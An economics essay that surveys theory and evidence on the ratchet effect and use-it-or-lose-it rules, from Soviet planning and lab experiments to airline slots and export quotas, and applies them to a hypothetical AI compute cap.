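A planner that can commit always does at least as well as one that can't because, as Freixas and colleagues point out, it could promise to do whatever it would have done anyway. They also cite Holmstrom's finding that a revision procedure announced in advance beats a fixed target despite the ratchet effect. *The ratchet, tautness, and managerial behavior in soviet-type economies* (1987) shows that planners can use a ratchet to get managers to reveal how fast their average capacity is growing. A regulator that can bind itself therefore still has reasons to revise allowances.

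Yet planners seldom bind themselves. Freixas and colleagues suggest that some don't see the benefit. Others can't make a believable promise, because they can change the scheme later and a successor may not feel bound by it. Long-term plans also take a lot of work to write when there are many firms. Planners also keep learning from other sources, so a complete promise would have to state in advance how they would respond to each piece of news.

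Laffont and Tirole put changes of government first among the reasons for revision, because "the current administration cannot bind future ones". They add that a planner about to leave office cares less about the following year than the firm does. The planner therefore gains even less from paying firms to reveal how efficient they are, which makes pooling, where efficient and inefficient firms behave alike, more likely.

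All of these reasons apply to AI compute, and the need to respond to news is probably the strongest. A regulator that had promised never to change anyone's allowance couldn't respond when better algorithms weakened the cap. So it would want to keep the right to revise allowances, but a right to revise them in response to news about algorithms is hard to separate from a right to revise them in response to how much compute a firm used. Governments can make some promises harder to break, though these models mostly assume that they can't.

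*Is Learning Effective in Dynamic Strategic Interactions?* (2025) studies repeated games in which a leader announces a strategy and a follower, whose type never changes, responds. A leader that can commit gains on average, in most such games, by adjusting its strategy as it learns about the follower, while a leader that can't commit runs into the ratchet effect.

*Hidden Commitment Power Is Powerless* (2026) treats commitment as a matter of degree. Its principal (the party that sets the terms) always wants the agent to do more, but the more the agent does, the more the principal gains by breaking its promise. Each principal can therefore ask for only so much and still keep its promise, and the limit is higher for principals that gain less from breaking it. Similarly, a compute regulator gains little by taking 5 spare units that a firm reveals, but if the firm reveals 40, the regulator's promise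 is much harder to keep.

### What firms believe, and what nobody knows

A regulator might take usage figures at face value, or it might allow for firms' attempts to influence it. *The ratchet effect and the planner's expectations* (Roland and Szafarz, 1990) found that whether the ratchet effect appears in a Soviet-type economy depends strongly on what one assumes about the planner's expectations. The paper compared four cases. The planner either adjusts plans mechanically in the light of past results or forms rational expectations, using everything it knows, including how managers are likely to react. In either case, the manager may believe that the planner does one or the other.

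The 60-or-100 example gives some idea of why regulators revise allowances anyway. If 70 firms in 100 are low-need, a naive regulator gives 100 units to every firm that used 100, so all 70 waste compute. A regulator that knows some of those firms are faking cuts the allowances of 45% of them, and only 50 low-need firms waste compute, though the regulator still can't tell which ones. Firms' beliefs also matter, since a firm that thinks the regulator is naive will waste compute even if the regulator isn't.

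In the models so far, the firm knows its own needs or abilities. But in January, neither an AI firm nor anyone else may know how much compute the firm will need by December. *The Ratchet Effect Re-examined* (Bhaskar, 2014) studies a worker and an employer who are both unsure at first how hard a job is, for instance because the machinery is new. They learn from the results, but only the worker knows how much effort went into them. If the worker slacks a little, the results are worse, so the employer concludes that the job is harder than it is and sets easier terms for the next year.

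Bhaskar shows that the employer can't fix this by paying more for good results. If pay rises steeply enough with results to stop the worker from slacking, the worker can profit by overworking this year, looking good, and quitting if next year's terms are too demanding. So in the first year the employer can get the worker to make no effort or the maximum effort, but nothing in between. In milder versions of the model, the employer can induce intermediate effort if both sides sign a binding long-term contract. It can also do so if the worker's alternatives to the job are uncertain and private, because a tiny change in the terms then no longer determines whether the worker quits.

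*Solving Problems of Unknown Difficulty* (2026) has a similar setting, in which an agent explores a problem and shares the reward with a principal. A principal limited to one-period contracts offers the same share in every period. It would like to influence what the agent does now by promising later rewards, but it can't commit to those promises.

### Many years together

Most of these models last for two periods, but a longer relationship does not necessarily let a regulator learn gradually. In *Dynamic contracting with limited commitment and the ratchet effect*, Gerardi and Maestri (2020) model an employer who can offer only one-year contracts to a worker whose production costs are either high or low. The relationship can last for as many years as both wish. If both sides care little about the future, the employer learns the worker's costs within a limited number of years. If they care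 a lot about it, the employer can learn them only by driving the high-cost worker away.

The same two temptations as before make it hard to separate low-cost workers from high-cost ones. A low-cost worker who passes for high-cost enjoys easy terms for many years, so only a very generous contract will persuade that worker to reveal their costs. But a high-cost worker will accept the same contract for a year and then leave. Gerardi and Maestri give an exact threshold for when the employer can't separate the two and keep both. At a 10% annual discount rate, separation fails when the ideal output of a high-cost worker is more than about a tenth of the maximum. If the employer revises the contract every quarter, the threshold falls to about 2.4%. More frequent revision gives the employer more chances to use what it knows about workers' costs, but makes those costs harder to learn.

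A very patient employer either offers terms that the high-cost worker can accept, and never learns which type each worker is, or offers terms that only the low-cost worker can accept, and the high-cost worker leaves. If the employer could earn 10 a year from a worker it knew to be low-cost and 6 from one it knew to be high-cost, it would choose the tougher terms when it thought the chance of a low-cost worker was above 60%. An employer that could commit to its future terms would need to be more confident than that before it drove the high-cost worker away.

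A compute regulator would face the equivalent choice between giving every firm 100 units and giving every firm 60. The lower allowance would leave all the firms that need 100 units without enough compute, and some of them might shut down or move.

Gerardi and Maestri also found that an employer can do almost as well as if it could commit, provided that a worker who turns down a contract can be rehired later. The worker can then refuse bad terms without ending the relationship, and has good reason to, because accepting them once would lead to worse offers. The prospect of refusal restrains the employer. An AI firm can't turn down its allowance, but it could perhaps challenge it in court, which might have some of the same effect.

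Acharya and Ortner (2017), in *Progressive Learning*, found another. In their model, the value of the worker's output rises and falls over time, and everyone can see it. The employer learns the worker's cost mostly when business is poor, because it then doesn't want to hire a high-cost worker and can offer a wage that only a low-cost worker would accept. A low-cost worker who accepts can no longer pass for high-cost later, but that loses them little if business will probably stay poor. In the two-period version, if the second period counts three times as much as the first, the worker accepts only if the chance of another bad period is at least two thirds.

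If bad times keep returning and are bad enough, the employer eventually learns everything it needs and earns as much as if it had known the worker's type from the start. If the outlook is always good, it never learns anything. In some cases, the order of good and bad years early on permanently affects the employer's profits.

In the compute example, a slump that halved the chance of winning the large customer would reduce the value of a spare unit to 91 cents. Wasting a unit would still cost $1, so every low-need firm would stop wasting units. The regulator would then learn which firms had low needs, and could keep using that knowledge after demand recovered. A cap that began in a slump might therefore fit firms' needs quite well for years, while the same cap introduced during a boom could keep giving every firm 100 units.

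### Do these results hold for AI?

AI differs from these settings in at least three ways that matter: there are only a few firms, their needs change from year to year, and they can't easily leave.

Most of the models have one principal and one agent, so the small number of firms makes little difference to them. But a regulator with only a few firms to oversee could study each one closely, and the job logs that Dean and Larsen propose would show more than total compute use. A firm could still pass off low-value work as research, but it would have to put some effort into making the jobs look real.

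A regulator could also compare firms, for example by giving each of five firms the average of what all five used. A low-need firm that wasted 40 units would spend $40 to raise its own allowance by 8, which is worth about $15 to it, so no firm would do this alone. But firms with different needs would all get the same allowance, and five firms that all needed 60 units could gain $33 each if they all used 100. Bhaskar cites workplace studies in which workers agreed to hold output down and punished those who didn't, and therefore doubts that comparing workers does much to solve the ratchet effect. Five AI companies would find it easier to collude than factory workers would, though competition might break their agreement. *Turning the Ratchet* (Ekmekci, Maestri and Wei, 2024) begins to extend the theory to several agents.

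Changing needs could make the ratchet effect better or worse. If a firm's use this year didn't help predict its needs next year, the regulator would have no reason to act on it and the firm would have no reason to inflate it. But moderate change makes the effect worse. If the chance that the low-need firm in the example will need 100 units next year rises from 20% to 40%, the regulator still cuts the allowance of a firm that used 60, since that firm will probably need only 60 again. The firm now values each spare unit twice as much, so its gain from wasting compute rises from $33 to about $105. The regulator stops cutting, and the waste ends, only when the chance passes 50%.

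A firm that knows its low use is temporary, like the one that paused its training run, has the strongest incentive to inflate its use. It will need the 40 units next year and earn a $10 profit on each, so it would spend up to $9.09 a unit on worthless jobs this year to keep them.

AI firms' needs change quickly, but a firm that uses a lot of compute one year will usually use a lot the next, so models that assume lasting differences between firms are probably the better guide. Laffont and Tirole found that even when a firm's efficiency changes slightly between the two years, the regulator still does better with full pooling than with a contract that separates every firm.

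The difficulty of leaving matters most for the two strongest results, the proofs that no contract can make every firm reveal itself and that no intermediate effort is possible. Both rely on a firm that collects a generous payment and quits. Laffont and Tirole cite work by Baron and Besanko, who found that a regulator can get firms to reveal themselves fully if the firms have to stay and the regulator has to treat them fairly. An AI company can't easily abandon its home market, so neither proof fully applies to it. But it could still take a payment for giving up allowance and then move its training abroad, if the cap didn't apply there.

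Firms pool in the 60-or-100 example, and hide in the two-type model of Freixas and colleagues, whether or not they can quit. If anything, a firm that can't quit has more reason to hide. In these models the regulator can't push a firm below what it would earn by quitting, which protects a firm that has revealed too much. Without that limit, the firm's only protection is that the regulator doesn't know how little it needs.

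In *Market Socialism and the Managerial Labour Market*, Roland and Sekkat argue that the government cannot make credible promises to the managers of state-owned factories because it is their only employer. Once the private sector is large enough to hire them, the government has to compete for them, and its promises become credible. By the same reasoning, a regulator might keep its word to AI firms that could go elsewhere, and those firms would then have less need to hide information from it.

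## Do people hold back when good results raise the next target?

Some of the best-known evidence that managers hide what their factories can do comes from the American economist Joseph Berliner's interviews with Soviet emigrants. They described managers in the 1930s and 1940s who hoarded spare capacity, workers and stocks. Directors had good reason to play safe, because if monthly output fell 1% short of the plan, they lost a bonus usually worth 20 to 50% of basic salary. Planners moved the target "Always up, never down", according to Grigoriadis's lecture notes on Berliner's 1952 account.

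Weitzman's planner lowers the target when output falls. If the target never falls, a manager who beats the plan loses far more in later bonuses. Suppose a factory would otherwise just meet its plan every year, λ is 0.5 and the discount rate is 10%. Producing one extra unit this year earns one unit's bonus but raises every later target by half a unit, and the resulting losses are worth five times that bonus today. Soviet managers did beat the plan only slightly, perhaps to be sure of not missing it. The plans fitted the factories so badly that some could presumably have beaten theirs by a lot.

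These are recollections, and nobody could check them against what the factories could have produced. Economists even disagreed about whether Soviet planners raised targets after good results. In 1980, David Granick argued from Soviet statistics that they did not. *The ministry, plan changes, and the ratchet in planning* replies with East German data showing that planners adjusted targets after the fact, partly in response to performance. It also reinterprets Granick's Soviet sources as evidence that the planners did raise targets.

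Researchers call planners' practice of raising targets after good results "target ratcheting", to distinguish it from the ratchet effect it may cause, in which people hold back to keep future targets low. Records of plans and results can show target ratcheting, but they can't show how much more a factory could have produced.

Some American workers admitted to holding back. In 1931 Stanley Mathewson reported on a tyre plant where workers on piece rates had raised their earnings to $12 a day. After the company cut the rate, they were careful not to earn more than $7. *Competition and the Ratchet Effect* (Charness, Kuhn and Villeval, 2011) studied the same situation in a laboratory experiment.

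### Able workers in the laboratory

In a laboratory, the experimenter decides how able each person is, and so knows who is holding back. An early experiment by Chaudhuri in 1998 found little holding back. Most of the people playing agents revealed how able they were in the first of two rounds, even when this would hurt them in the second, and the people playing principals often failed to take advantage. Charness and colleagues suspect that the game was too complicated and abstract for people to learn to play.

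Cooper, Kagel and colleagues (1999), in *Gaming against managers in incentive systems*, ran experiments in China with students and with managers who had dealt with planners in real life. Some sessions mentioned planners and managers, while others described the same game in neutral terms. In some sessions, the stakes were five times as high. Subjects moved towards pooling, but only gradually and never completely. Higher stakes made people play more strategically from the start. The realistic wording had the same effect on the managers but made little difference to the students, which suggests that the managers were drawing on their work experience.

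Charness and colleagues used a much simpler game. Their 159 participants, mostly engineering and business students in France, played either employers or able workers, while a computer played the less able workers. One worker in three was able. The worker rented a food stand from the employer for one week and then, in a second stage, for two more weeks. The first week's fee was always low. An able worker earned 35 units that week by producing a lot, or 22.5 by producing as little as a less able worker. The employer saw the output but not the worker's ability, and then chose a low or a high fee for the second stage. An able worker could earn 70 units in that stage if the fee was low and 34 if it was high.

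Hiding therefore cost 12.5 units in the first stage and could gain 36 in the second. When the game ended after the first stage, able workers produced a lot 93% of the time. With the second stage added, they did so only 38% of the time, and in 61% of cases they chose low output. (In the remaining 1% they turned the contract down.)

| | One employer per worker | Two employers per worker | Two workers per employer |
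|---|---|---|---|
| Able workers who hid in the first stage | 61% | 0% | 12% |
| Employers who charged the high fee after high output | 92% | 30% | 94% |
| Employers who charged the high fee after low output | 12% | 5% | 46% |
| Able workers' average earnings, in units | 80 | 104 | 44 |

When each worker had only one employer, employers punished high output almost every time. Given how employers behaved, an able worker could expect about 72 units from producing a lot in the first stage and about 88 from hiding their ability. Yet four of the 14 able workers never hid it, and a fifth chose almost at random. The other nine nearly always hid it after playing a few rounds.

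Competition changed this, whether it was between employers or between workers. When two employers bid for each worker, an employer who charged the high fee usually lost the worker to the other one. Able workers got at least one low offer 97% of the time, so they risked little by showing their ability. When two workers competed for each employer, able workers also stopped hiding their ability, but they were much worse off. Pretending to be less able gained them little, because employers charged the high fee almost half the time even after low output and often offered the job to the other worker first.

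The sample is small, with 14 able workers in the version that shows the effect. The high fee also left an able worker with half as much as the low fee did, and a milder penalty might have produced less hiding. But the difference from the one-stage game is hard to explain without the ratchet effect, because the same people faced the same first-week payoffs and changed their behaviour when a second stage followed.

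### Schools, warehouses and farms

To test this outside the laboratory, researchers need a setting where some people have less reason than others to worry about next year's target. Macartney (2016) found one in North Carolina. Under a scheme it set up in 1996, the state pays a bonus to a school's principal and all its teachers if its pupils' scores grow by a specified amount. Good scores this year therefore make next year's target harder to reach, if the pupils are still at the school.

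Schools cover different ranges of grades. Suppose one school ends at grade 5 and another continues to grade 8. If grade 5 pupils do very well, their target for grade 6 rises. The second school has to meet that higher target itself, while at the first school it falls on whichever school the pupils attend next, so the second school has more reason to hold back in grade 5.

Macartney found that schools did distort their teaching less when they had less time left with their pupils. Most of the effect came from how hard teachers worked, and a smaller part came from changes in who taught which class. A badly designed target can depress effort every year, which many studies can't easily tell apart from a ratchet effect. Macartney's method addresses this because a bad target would also depress effort in a school's last grade, so the difference between grades points to the ratchet. But school records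 don't measure effort, so the conclusion depends on inferring it from scores. Schools with more grades may also differ from those with fewer in ways the comparison can't fully remove.

By contrast, *Incentive Complexity, Bounded Rationality* (Abeler, Huffman and Raymond, 2025) reports a very small ratchet effect among warehouse workers whose current effort affected their future piece rates. In two field experiments with 3,000 workers, the incentives had a strong effect on effort. Abeler and colleagues think the ratchet effect was small because the scheme was so complicated that workers overlooked part of it. The workers put in more effort than fully rational workers would have, which was good for the company. This suggests that a company could avoid the ratchet effect, uncomfortable as the method is, by making the rule too hard to understand.

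Evidence from farming is also weak. Landowners can charge a fixed rent or take a share of the crop, and a tenant who shares the crop may fear that a good harvest will mean worse terms. Charness and colleagues describe a 1999 study by Allen and Lueck, who found limited evidence of a ratchet effect in crop-share contracts. Allen and Lueck concluded that the effect could not explain why landowners choose one kind of contract over the other.

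### Higher targets that are easier to reach

Many companies raise targets after good results, but Matějka, Mahlendorf and Schäffer (2024) argue in *The Ratchet Effect* that this doesn't prove that such increases discourage effort. They use a model to show that earlier tests can indicate a ratchet effect where there is none.

Suppose a branch with a target of 100 delivers 110, and its head office raises the target by half the gap (λ = 0.5), to 105. If the extra 10 came from a new customer who will stay, the branch can expect 110 again next year, so the new target is 5 units easier to beat than the old one was. If the extra 10 came from a month of overtime that nobody wants to repeat, the branch can expect only 100, so the new target is 5 units harder to reach. Someone who sees only the targets and results would find the same λ in both cases. In general, the higher target is easier if more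 than a share λ of the improvement lasts.

Managers can judge whether a higher target is actually harder to reach, so Matějka and colleagues looked at whether managers found their targets more difficult after a good year. They used nine annual surveys of senior managers and executives, from 2011 to 2019. As in earlier studies, targets rose after good results. But managers who had done well reported that their next targets were easier, so Matějka and colleagues reject the idea that the ratchet effect undermines these managers' incentives. The result was stronger where successful managers knew more than their bosses about future performance, and where the company could make more credible long-term promises. That fits the theory, in which managers benefit from what only they know, and hold back because they can't rely on the company's promises.

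It is strong evidence against the simple story, but it has two limitations. The result is an average, so managers whose good year came from a one-off push may still have faced harder targets. Managers who expect to be punished for a good year can also avoid having one, so the good years in the surveys may come mostly from managers who had little to fear.

### Employers who don't claw back the gains

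Wim Van der Stede, an accounting professor at the London School of Economics, and his co-authors came to a similar view using a survey of pay practices at 666 organisations. They found that the standard complaint, that earnings targets go up after a good year but don't come down after a bad one, holds for managers with a poor record. For managers with a good record, companies are reluctant to raise targets and often lower them after a miss.

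Good managers therefore keep fairly easy targets from year to year. Van der Stede thinks this can be good for everyone, since successful managers have no reason to leave money unearned and the others stay under pressure. He suspects it can't last indefinitely, but he couldn't tell from the survey how long it lasts. More worryingly, the company may interpret a bad year according to the manager's reputation, which would give a newcomer without a record the most reason to be careful.

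Strategic Finance's *Reversing the Ratchet Effect* gives the example of a salesperson with a quarterly goal of $250,000 who is on course for $300,000 or more. The salesperson will probably slow down, or ask customers to take delivery later, to avoid a higher goal next quarter. Trust between managers and staff also seems to matter. The article reports that managers build about 27% of past performance into new targets where trust is high, compared with 60% where it is low.

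If we read these shares as λ, Weitzman's formula gives the value of trust to an employee. At a 10% discount rate, an extra unit of output effectively earns about a quarter of the nominal bonus when λ is 0.27, and about a seventh when it is 0.6. Even a quarter is a weak incentive. If staff who trust their managers keep going after they reach their goals, according to the article, they probably expect better treatment than a fixed formula would give them.

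Bol and Lill, two accounting researchers, explain this as an unwritten agreement. The boss lets staff keep the gains from extra effort or a lucky year, and in return the staff don't hold back. The boss needs to be able to tell why results were good, which is easier with figures from similar units. Trust built up over years can sustain the agreement even when such information is scarce. But trust doesn't arise at random, and managers who earn it may also be better at setting targets.

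IESE Business School's *The Tao of target setting* (2015) describes a study by Aranda, Arellano and Dávila of how supervisors at a large travel company compared branches when setting targets. The study followed 376 branches in 18 regions over five years. The branches were easy to compare because they sold the same products and were of similar size. If every branch improved, the gain probably came from something lasting, such as new technology, and supervisors could safely raise the targets. If only one branch improved, the gain was more likely to come from unusual effort, and supervisors who knew this raised its next target by less. Employees also had less to gain from holding back, since one branch's results barely move the average.

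The study mostly covers how supervisors set targets and has less evidence on how much effort staff withheld. It also relies on having hundreds of near-identical branches. A regulator comparing five AI companies that build different products would learn much less about why one of them had a good year.

### Firms that hide what their models can do

The experiment with a single employer, in which most able workers hid their ability, is the closest laboratory match for a regulator that tightens allowances as models become more capable. AI companies compete for customers, but they all answer to the same regulator unless they move abroad. Able workers in the experiment gave up more than a third of their first-stage pay to protect later earnings, so a firm might well accept a modest loss of sales to keep its compute.

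The warehouse result gives an AI regulator little reassurance. Workers may overlook a complicated formula, but a company whose allowance is worth billions would pay people to study it, and could use its own models to do the calculations. The managers in Cooper and colleagues' experiment, who recognised the game from their own work, are probably a better guide to how such a company would behave.

The evidence from companies that leave good managers with easy targets is also hard to apply to AI compute allowances. An employer has a reason to be generous, because it loses money when a good manager holds back or resigns. A regulator that wants to slow AI down lacks that reason, since it loses nothing when a firm makes less progress and might welcome the slowdown.

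In the laboratory and the schools, people who held back really did produce or teach less, whereas an AI firm could build a stronger model and conceal it. This is the biggest gap between these studies and AI. If the firm responded to a capability rule by building weaker models, the rule would be working as intended. Concealment is the danger because progress would continue at full speed while the regulator believed it had slowed. None of these studies tested this kind of hiding. The closest case is the salesperson who moves deliveries into the next quarter, since the sales are real and only their date is false.

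The experiments could also understate how often AI firms would hold back, since a firm may lose little by doing so. But many employees would have to keep the secret, and any of them could report it. Students who chose low output in the experiments had no colleagues who could report them, so the results don't measure how much that risk would deter a firm.

Macartney's approach suggests one way to look for concealment. Firms have less reason to hide good results once the regulator has set allowances for the last time. If a cap had a fixed end date and scores on the regulator's test jumped soon after that last decision, the jump would be evidence that firms had been holding back. The regulator would need to compare it with progress at companies outside the cap, because models improve quickly anyway. It would also learn this too late to use it in setting allowances.

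## Do holders overuse an allowance to protect the next one?

Under a compute cap, holders are tempted to overuse their allowance rather than hold back, and rules in other fields have created the same temptation for decades. Airlines lose take-off and landing rights that they don't use, Hong Kong's clothing exporters lost quota that they didn't fill, and many government agencies lose any money left at the end of the financial year. Holders do respond to these rules, but the best-known figures for the waste are unreliable, and the amount wasted depends heavily on how much leeway a rule gives.

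### Flying to keep a slot

At a crowded airport, an airline needs a slot to take off or land at a set time on a set day. A coordinator hands out slots in weekly series for a seven-month summer season or a five-month winter season. An airline that uses at least 80% of a series keeps it for the same season next year. If it uses less, the whole series goes into a pool for other airlines. The rule comes from a 1993 EU regulation, which Britain kept after Brexit. *Gatwick v Secretary of State for Transport*, a High Court judgment (Johnson, 2026), cites evidence that a weekly slot at Heathrow is worth £812,000.

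Under the formula with λ, every idle unit reduces the firm's next allowance. An airline can leave a fifth of a series of slots unused without penalty, but one more cancellation loses it the whole series. The summer 2026 season had 30 weeks, so an airline had to use a weekly slot 24 times to keep it. An airline with enough passengers for 26 flights could cancel the other four without losing the slot. One with enough for only 20 had to add four flights, each protecting about £203,000 of slot value. One with enough for two had to add 22, each protecting only £37,000, and might sensibly let the slot go. The incentive to run wasteful flights is therefore strongest when demand falls just short of the threshold.

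An airline can also choose the cheapest way to use a slot, since slots aren't tied to routes. Kösters, Meier and Sieg (2023), in *Effects of the use-it-or-lose-it rule on airline strategy and climate*, model an airline that has to fly more than it wants to, and find that it adds mostly short flights in smaller planes. They cite a 2012 study by the US Government Accountability Office, which found more frequent flights, smaller planes and more empty seats at airports with slot limits. That fits the theory, but business travellers at busy airports like a choice of departure times, which would produce some of the same pattern.

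### The 18,000 flights

The pandemic strained the rule far more. In March 2020, as passenger numbers collapsed, Lufthansa's chief executive, Carsten Spohr, asked for a suspension so that airlines wouldn't have to fly empty planes (Fortune, 2020). The EU suspended the rule for a year and then brought it back in steps. The table combines the thresholds from Kösters and colleagues with later ones from CAPA's *EU states agree on temporary airport slot waiver for winter 2022/23* (2022).

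| Season | Share of a series an airline had to use |
|---|---|
| Summer 2020 and winter 2020/21 | None |
| Summer 2021 and winter 2021/22 | 50% |
| Summer 2022 | 64% |
| Winter 2022/23 | 75% |
| Summer 2023 | 80% |

The argument over "ghost flights" broke out in the winter of 2021/22, when the threshold was 50%. Spohr said that Lufthansa would have to fly 18,000 unnecessary flights to secure its slots. The group had already cut 33,000 flights that winter, according to DW's *EU airlines seek relief to avoid 'ghost flights'*. But its spokesperson told DW that the 18,000 were ordinary flights, open for booking but with weak demand, and that none was a ghost flight.

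Lufthansa was lobbying for looser rules at the time, so it had a reason to give a high number. A European Commission official, who was defending the rules, told reporters there was no evidence of empty flights from any airline. The official put European traffic that winter at 73 to 78% of its 2019 level, RTÉ reported. That is well above 50%, but an average for all of Europe is weak evidence about an airline whose own demand had fallen much further.

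According to CNN, Greenpeace then estimated the total for Europe by dividing Lufthansa's figure of 18,000 by the airline's 17% share of European traffic, which gives about 106,000 flights. This assumes that every other airline was as short of passengers as Lufthansa, but Wizz Air wasn't. Its chief executive wanted airlines that couldn't use their slots to give them up to rivals.

Counting empty planes also doesn't settle whether airlines fly them just to keep their airport slots. The Independent reported 14,472 empty or nearly empty departures from British airports over 19 months of the pandemic, about 25 a day. But the figure included cargo and repatriation flights, and Britain had relaxed its slot rule during the period. The aviation minister said airlines therefore hadn't needed to fly empty planes to keep their slots, according to LBC's *More than 14,000 ‘ghost flights’ left UK airports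 during pandemic*. If so, those planes flew empty or nearly empty for other reasons.

### Handing slots back

The British government ran something closer to a test in 2026, after the war with Iran had closed the Strait of Hormuz and pushed up airlines' fuel costs by almost 40%. In June, partly to prevent ghost flights, ministers let airlines hand back up to 10% of their slots at each airport, half by July and half by October, and left the returned slots out of the 80% calculation. Airlines didn't have to give a reason, but they had to give passengers 14 days' notice and, in most cases, have held the same slots the summer before.

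Airlines handed back only 7,564 of the 970,278 summer slots in the scheme, or 0.8%, according to *Utilisation of the UK Governments alleviation related to fuel Situation* (2026) by ACL, the company that allocates slots at British airports. The airlines that returned a large share of what they were allowed to were mostly long-haul, some of them from the Middle East. At Heathrow, Virgin Atlantic returned 606 of the 672 slots it was allowed to return by July, and Qatar Airways returned 176 of its 177 in the second round. easyJet's British airline returned two of 52,030 slots at Manchester and Luton combined.

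Gatwick Airport had gone to court to stop the scheme, saying it would lose between £28 million and £46 million. The court dismissed the claim, and airlines also returned 0.8% of Gatwick's summer slots.

An airline running a flight only to protect a slot could have dropped it without risk, so the low take-up suggests that there were few such flights. Take-up is a rough measure, because airlines could also drop flights within their ordinary 20% margin and never report them as returned. But that also supports the conclusion that a 20% margin absorbs most of the cancellations airlines want in a year of fairly normal demand. The rule causes serious waste when demand collapses, and regulators then tend to suspend it.

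Regulators don't always agree on when to grant waivers. In 2026 the European Commission refused a general waiver and told airlines to rely on the existing exemptions for events outside their control (A&O Shearman, *European Commission holds back aviation relief amid Middle East crisis*). The US Federal Aviation Administration has extended slot relief in New York because it is short of air traffic controllers (Corry, 2026, *US FAA extends slot relief at New York airports*).

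### Shipping to keep a licence

Hong Kong ran a stricter rule for its clothing exporters. Under the Multi-Fibre Arrangement, rich countries limited imports of clothing from poorer ones, with a separate quota for each type of garment. Hong Kong's government divided each quota among its exporters in proportion to their past shipments, and then revised the shares every year. Krishna and Tan (1992), in *License Price Paths*, set out the rules:

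- A firm that used less than 95% of its quota got only the amount it had used the next year.
- A firm that used 95% or more kept all of it.
- A firm that used 95% or more and transferred none of it to other firms also got a share of any growth in the quota.

Suppose an exporter had a quota of 1,000 dozen shirts. If it shipped 940 dozen, its next quota was 940 dozen, but if it shipped 950, it kept the full 1,000. Shipping the last 10 dozen therefore preserved 60 dozen of quota a year. At a 10% discount rate, and assuming that the quota system lasted and licence prices stayed level, those 60 dozen a year were worth as much as 600 dozen of this year's licences. The exporter would therefore have shipped the last 10 dozen even at a large loss.

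The quota system also let a firm with a slack year keep its record by transferring quota temporarily, an option airlines lack under the plain 80% rule. The other firm shipped the shirts, but the original holder got the credit for using the quota. A firm that made any transfer lost its share of growth, and one that lent out half its quota or more risked a cut. In a permanent transfer, the record passed to the buyer as well.

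The difference between the price of a permanent licence and that of a temporary one is the value of the record, meaning the right to future licences. Krishna and Tan call this the renewal value, and show that the price of a temporary licence can fall below zero. Suppose that shipping a dozen shirts loses $2 in a bad month, but the right to next year's licence is worth $5. The holder gains by shipping at a loss, and would also pay another firm up to $2 to ship instead. That deal works only if the holder can check that the other firm ships, since it might take the money and ship nothing.

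Krishna and Tan then examined monthly licence prices and use for 22 types of garment from 1982 to 1988, looking for signs that big holders were rigging the market. Where a few firms held most of the licences, those firms released fewer of them early in the year, and early prices were higher, though the estimates are fairly imprecise. Krishna and Tan argue that these firms could change only when in the year licences were used, because they would have lost part of next year's quota if they had held licences back all year.

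That is a point in favour of the rule, but they inferred it from the penalty and did not measure it. They explain precisely why Hong Kong exporters had an incentive to ship shirts only to keep their quota, but they did not estimate how many shirts exporters shipped for that reason, so the case is little evidence of how much waste the incentive caused.

### Spending before the year ends

The best measurements come from the American government. Most federal agencies have to spend their money by the end of the financial year in September or lose it. Liebman and Mahoney (2017), in *Do Expiring Budgets Lead to Wasteful Year-End Spending?*, used contract-level data on nearly all federal purchasing and found that agencies spent 4.9 times as much in the last week of the year as in an average week before it, which is almost 9% of the year's spending.

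A year-end rush isn't necessarily wasteful, since an agency might delay its purchases and still choose them well. To check this, Liebman and Mahoney looked at large IT projects, which the government rates for quality. Projects that agencies bought in the last week of the year had substantially lower ratings. In an earlier version of the paper (2013), they estimated that these projects had 2.2 to 5.6 times the usual odds of a below-average score.

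They explain the rush without assuming that agencies fear a smaller budget next year. An agency doesn't know in January what it will need by September, so it keeps a reserve. If no emergency comes, it has to spend the reserve quickly on whatever is available. The money is worth nothing to the agency after the deadline, so even a poor project seems better than none.

One agency, the Department of Justice, can carry unused IT money over to the next year, and its IT spending showed no year-end surge or drop in quality. If agencies rushed to spend mainly because they feared a smaller budget, the department should have rushed too, since Congress would still have seen leftover money as a sign that it could manage with less. Most of the surge at other agencies is therefore more likely to happen because their money expires at the end of the year. But this evidence covers only one department and one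 type of spending, and the department may differ from others in ways unrelated to the carryover rule.

Fear of a cut still matters, however. According to a summary by Chicago Booth, the University of Chicago's business school, the researchers say that extending the arrangement to other agencies would require Congress to promise to preserve carried-over money in future budgets. Without that promise, they say, agencies would probably refuse to carry any over. Expiry seems to explain more of agencies' present behaviour than fear of a cut does, but removing expiry alone would leave that fear in place. The research doesn't estimate how much of the surge each one causes.

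The split is clearer for airlines. An unused slot expires, but that gives an airline no reason to fly at a loss. It does so only to keep its series of slots for next year, so all of the waste comes from the fear of losing the baseline. The same is true of an exporter who shipped shirts below cost.

An official who spends leftover public money on a bad project loses nothing by it, whereas an airline pays for its own fuel. AI firms also pay their own bills, so an allowance that merely expired would cause much less waste than the federal figures suggest.

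### When the rule is worth its waste

Rules like these exist to stop companies from holding unused rights that others need. Without such a rule, an airline with old rights at a full airport could leave its slots empty to keep a competitor out. Gatwick's chief executive told the court that the 80% rule was critical to running an airport efficiently. The British government's assessment of its 2026 scheme listed reduced competition among the drawbacks, because new airlines would find it harder to build up slots.

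Airports made the same complaint more bluntly. ACI EUROPE (2026), which represents them, pointed out that ministers had agreed to let other airlines use the returned slots. It argued that if others wanted to fly, there was demand, and the waiver simply protected the established airlines from commercial risk.

The rule does little to help entrants, though. It takes slots only from airlines that value them at less than the cost of keeping up 80% use, and large airlines will pay the most to protect the most valuable slots. Hong Kong's rule favored existing firms even more, because those that filled their quotas also got the growth in quota. *Trade Liberalization and Embedded Institutional Reform* (Khandelwal, Schott and Wei, 2011) found that when clothing quotas on mainland China ended, the surge in exports came mainly from new exporters, and concluded that the government had not been giving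 quota to the most productive firms. The mainland government had its own way of allocating quota, so the finding is not direct evidence about Hong Kong's rule, but it is a warning against leaving quota with the wrong firms under any rule.

Overuse can also do some good. In the model of Kösters and colleagues, an airline without competitors offers fewer flights than would be best for everyone. Making it fly slightly more than it wants reduces its profit, but passengers get more departure times and the airport earns more fees, so there is a net gain. If the airport has far more capacity than the airline would choose to use, there is a net loss. Kösters and colleagues advise caution in applying the model because most airports have several airlines.

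These cases suggest that taking away unused rights makes sense when someone else is waiting for them, the extra use benefits somebody, and the holder can't sell them. If holders can sell, leaving rights idle already means giving up the sale price, and only a holder who gains by keeping them from a rival will do that.

A compute cap meant to slow AI down fits this list badly, because idle chips at an AI lab are more or less what the regulator wanted, whereas an idle slot at Heathrow is a loss to travellers. The argument about entrants still applies, since a large lab could hold allowance it doesn't need while a start-up goes without. But the large lab could protect its allowance by running its chips, which would leave the start-up no better off.

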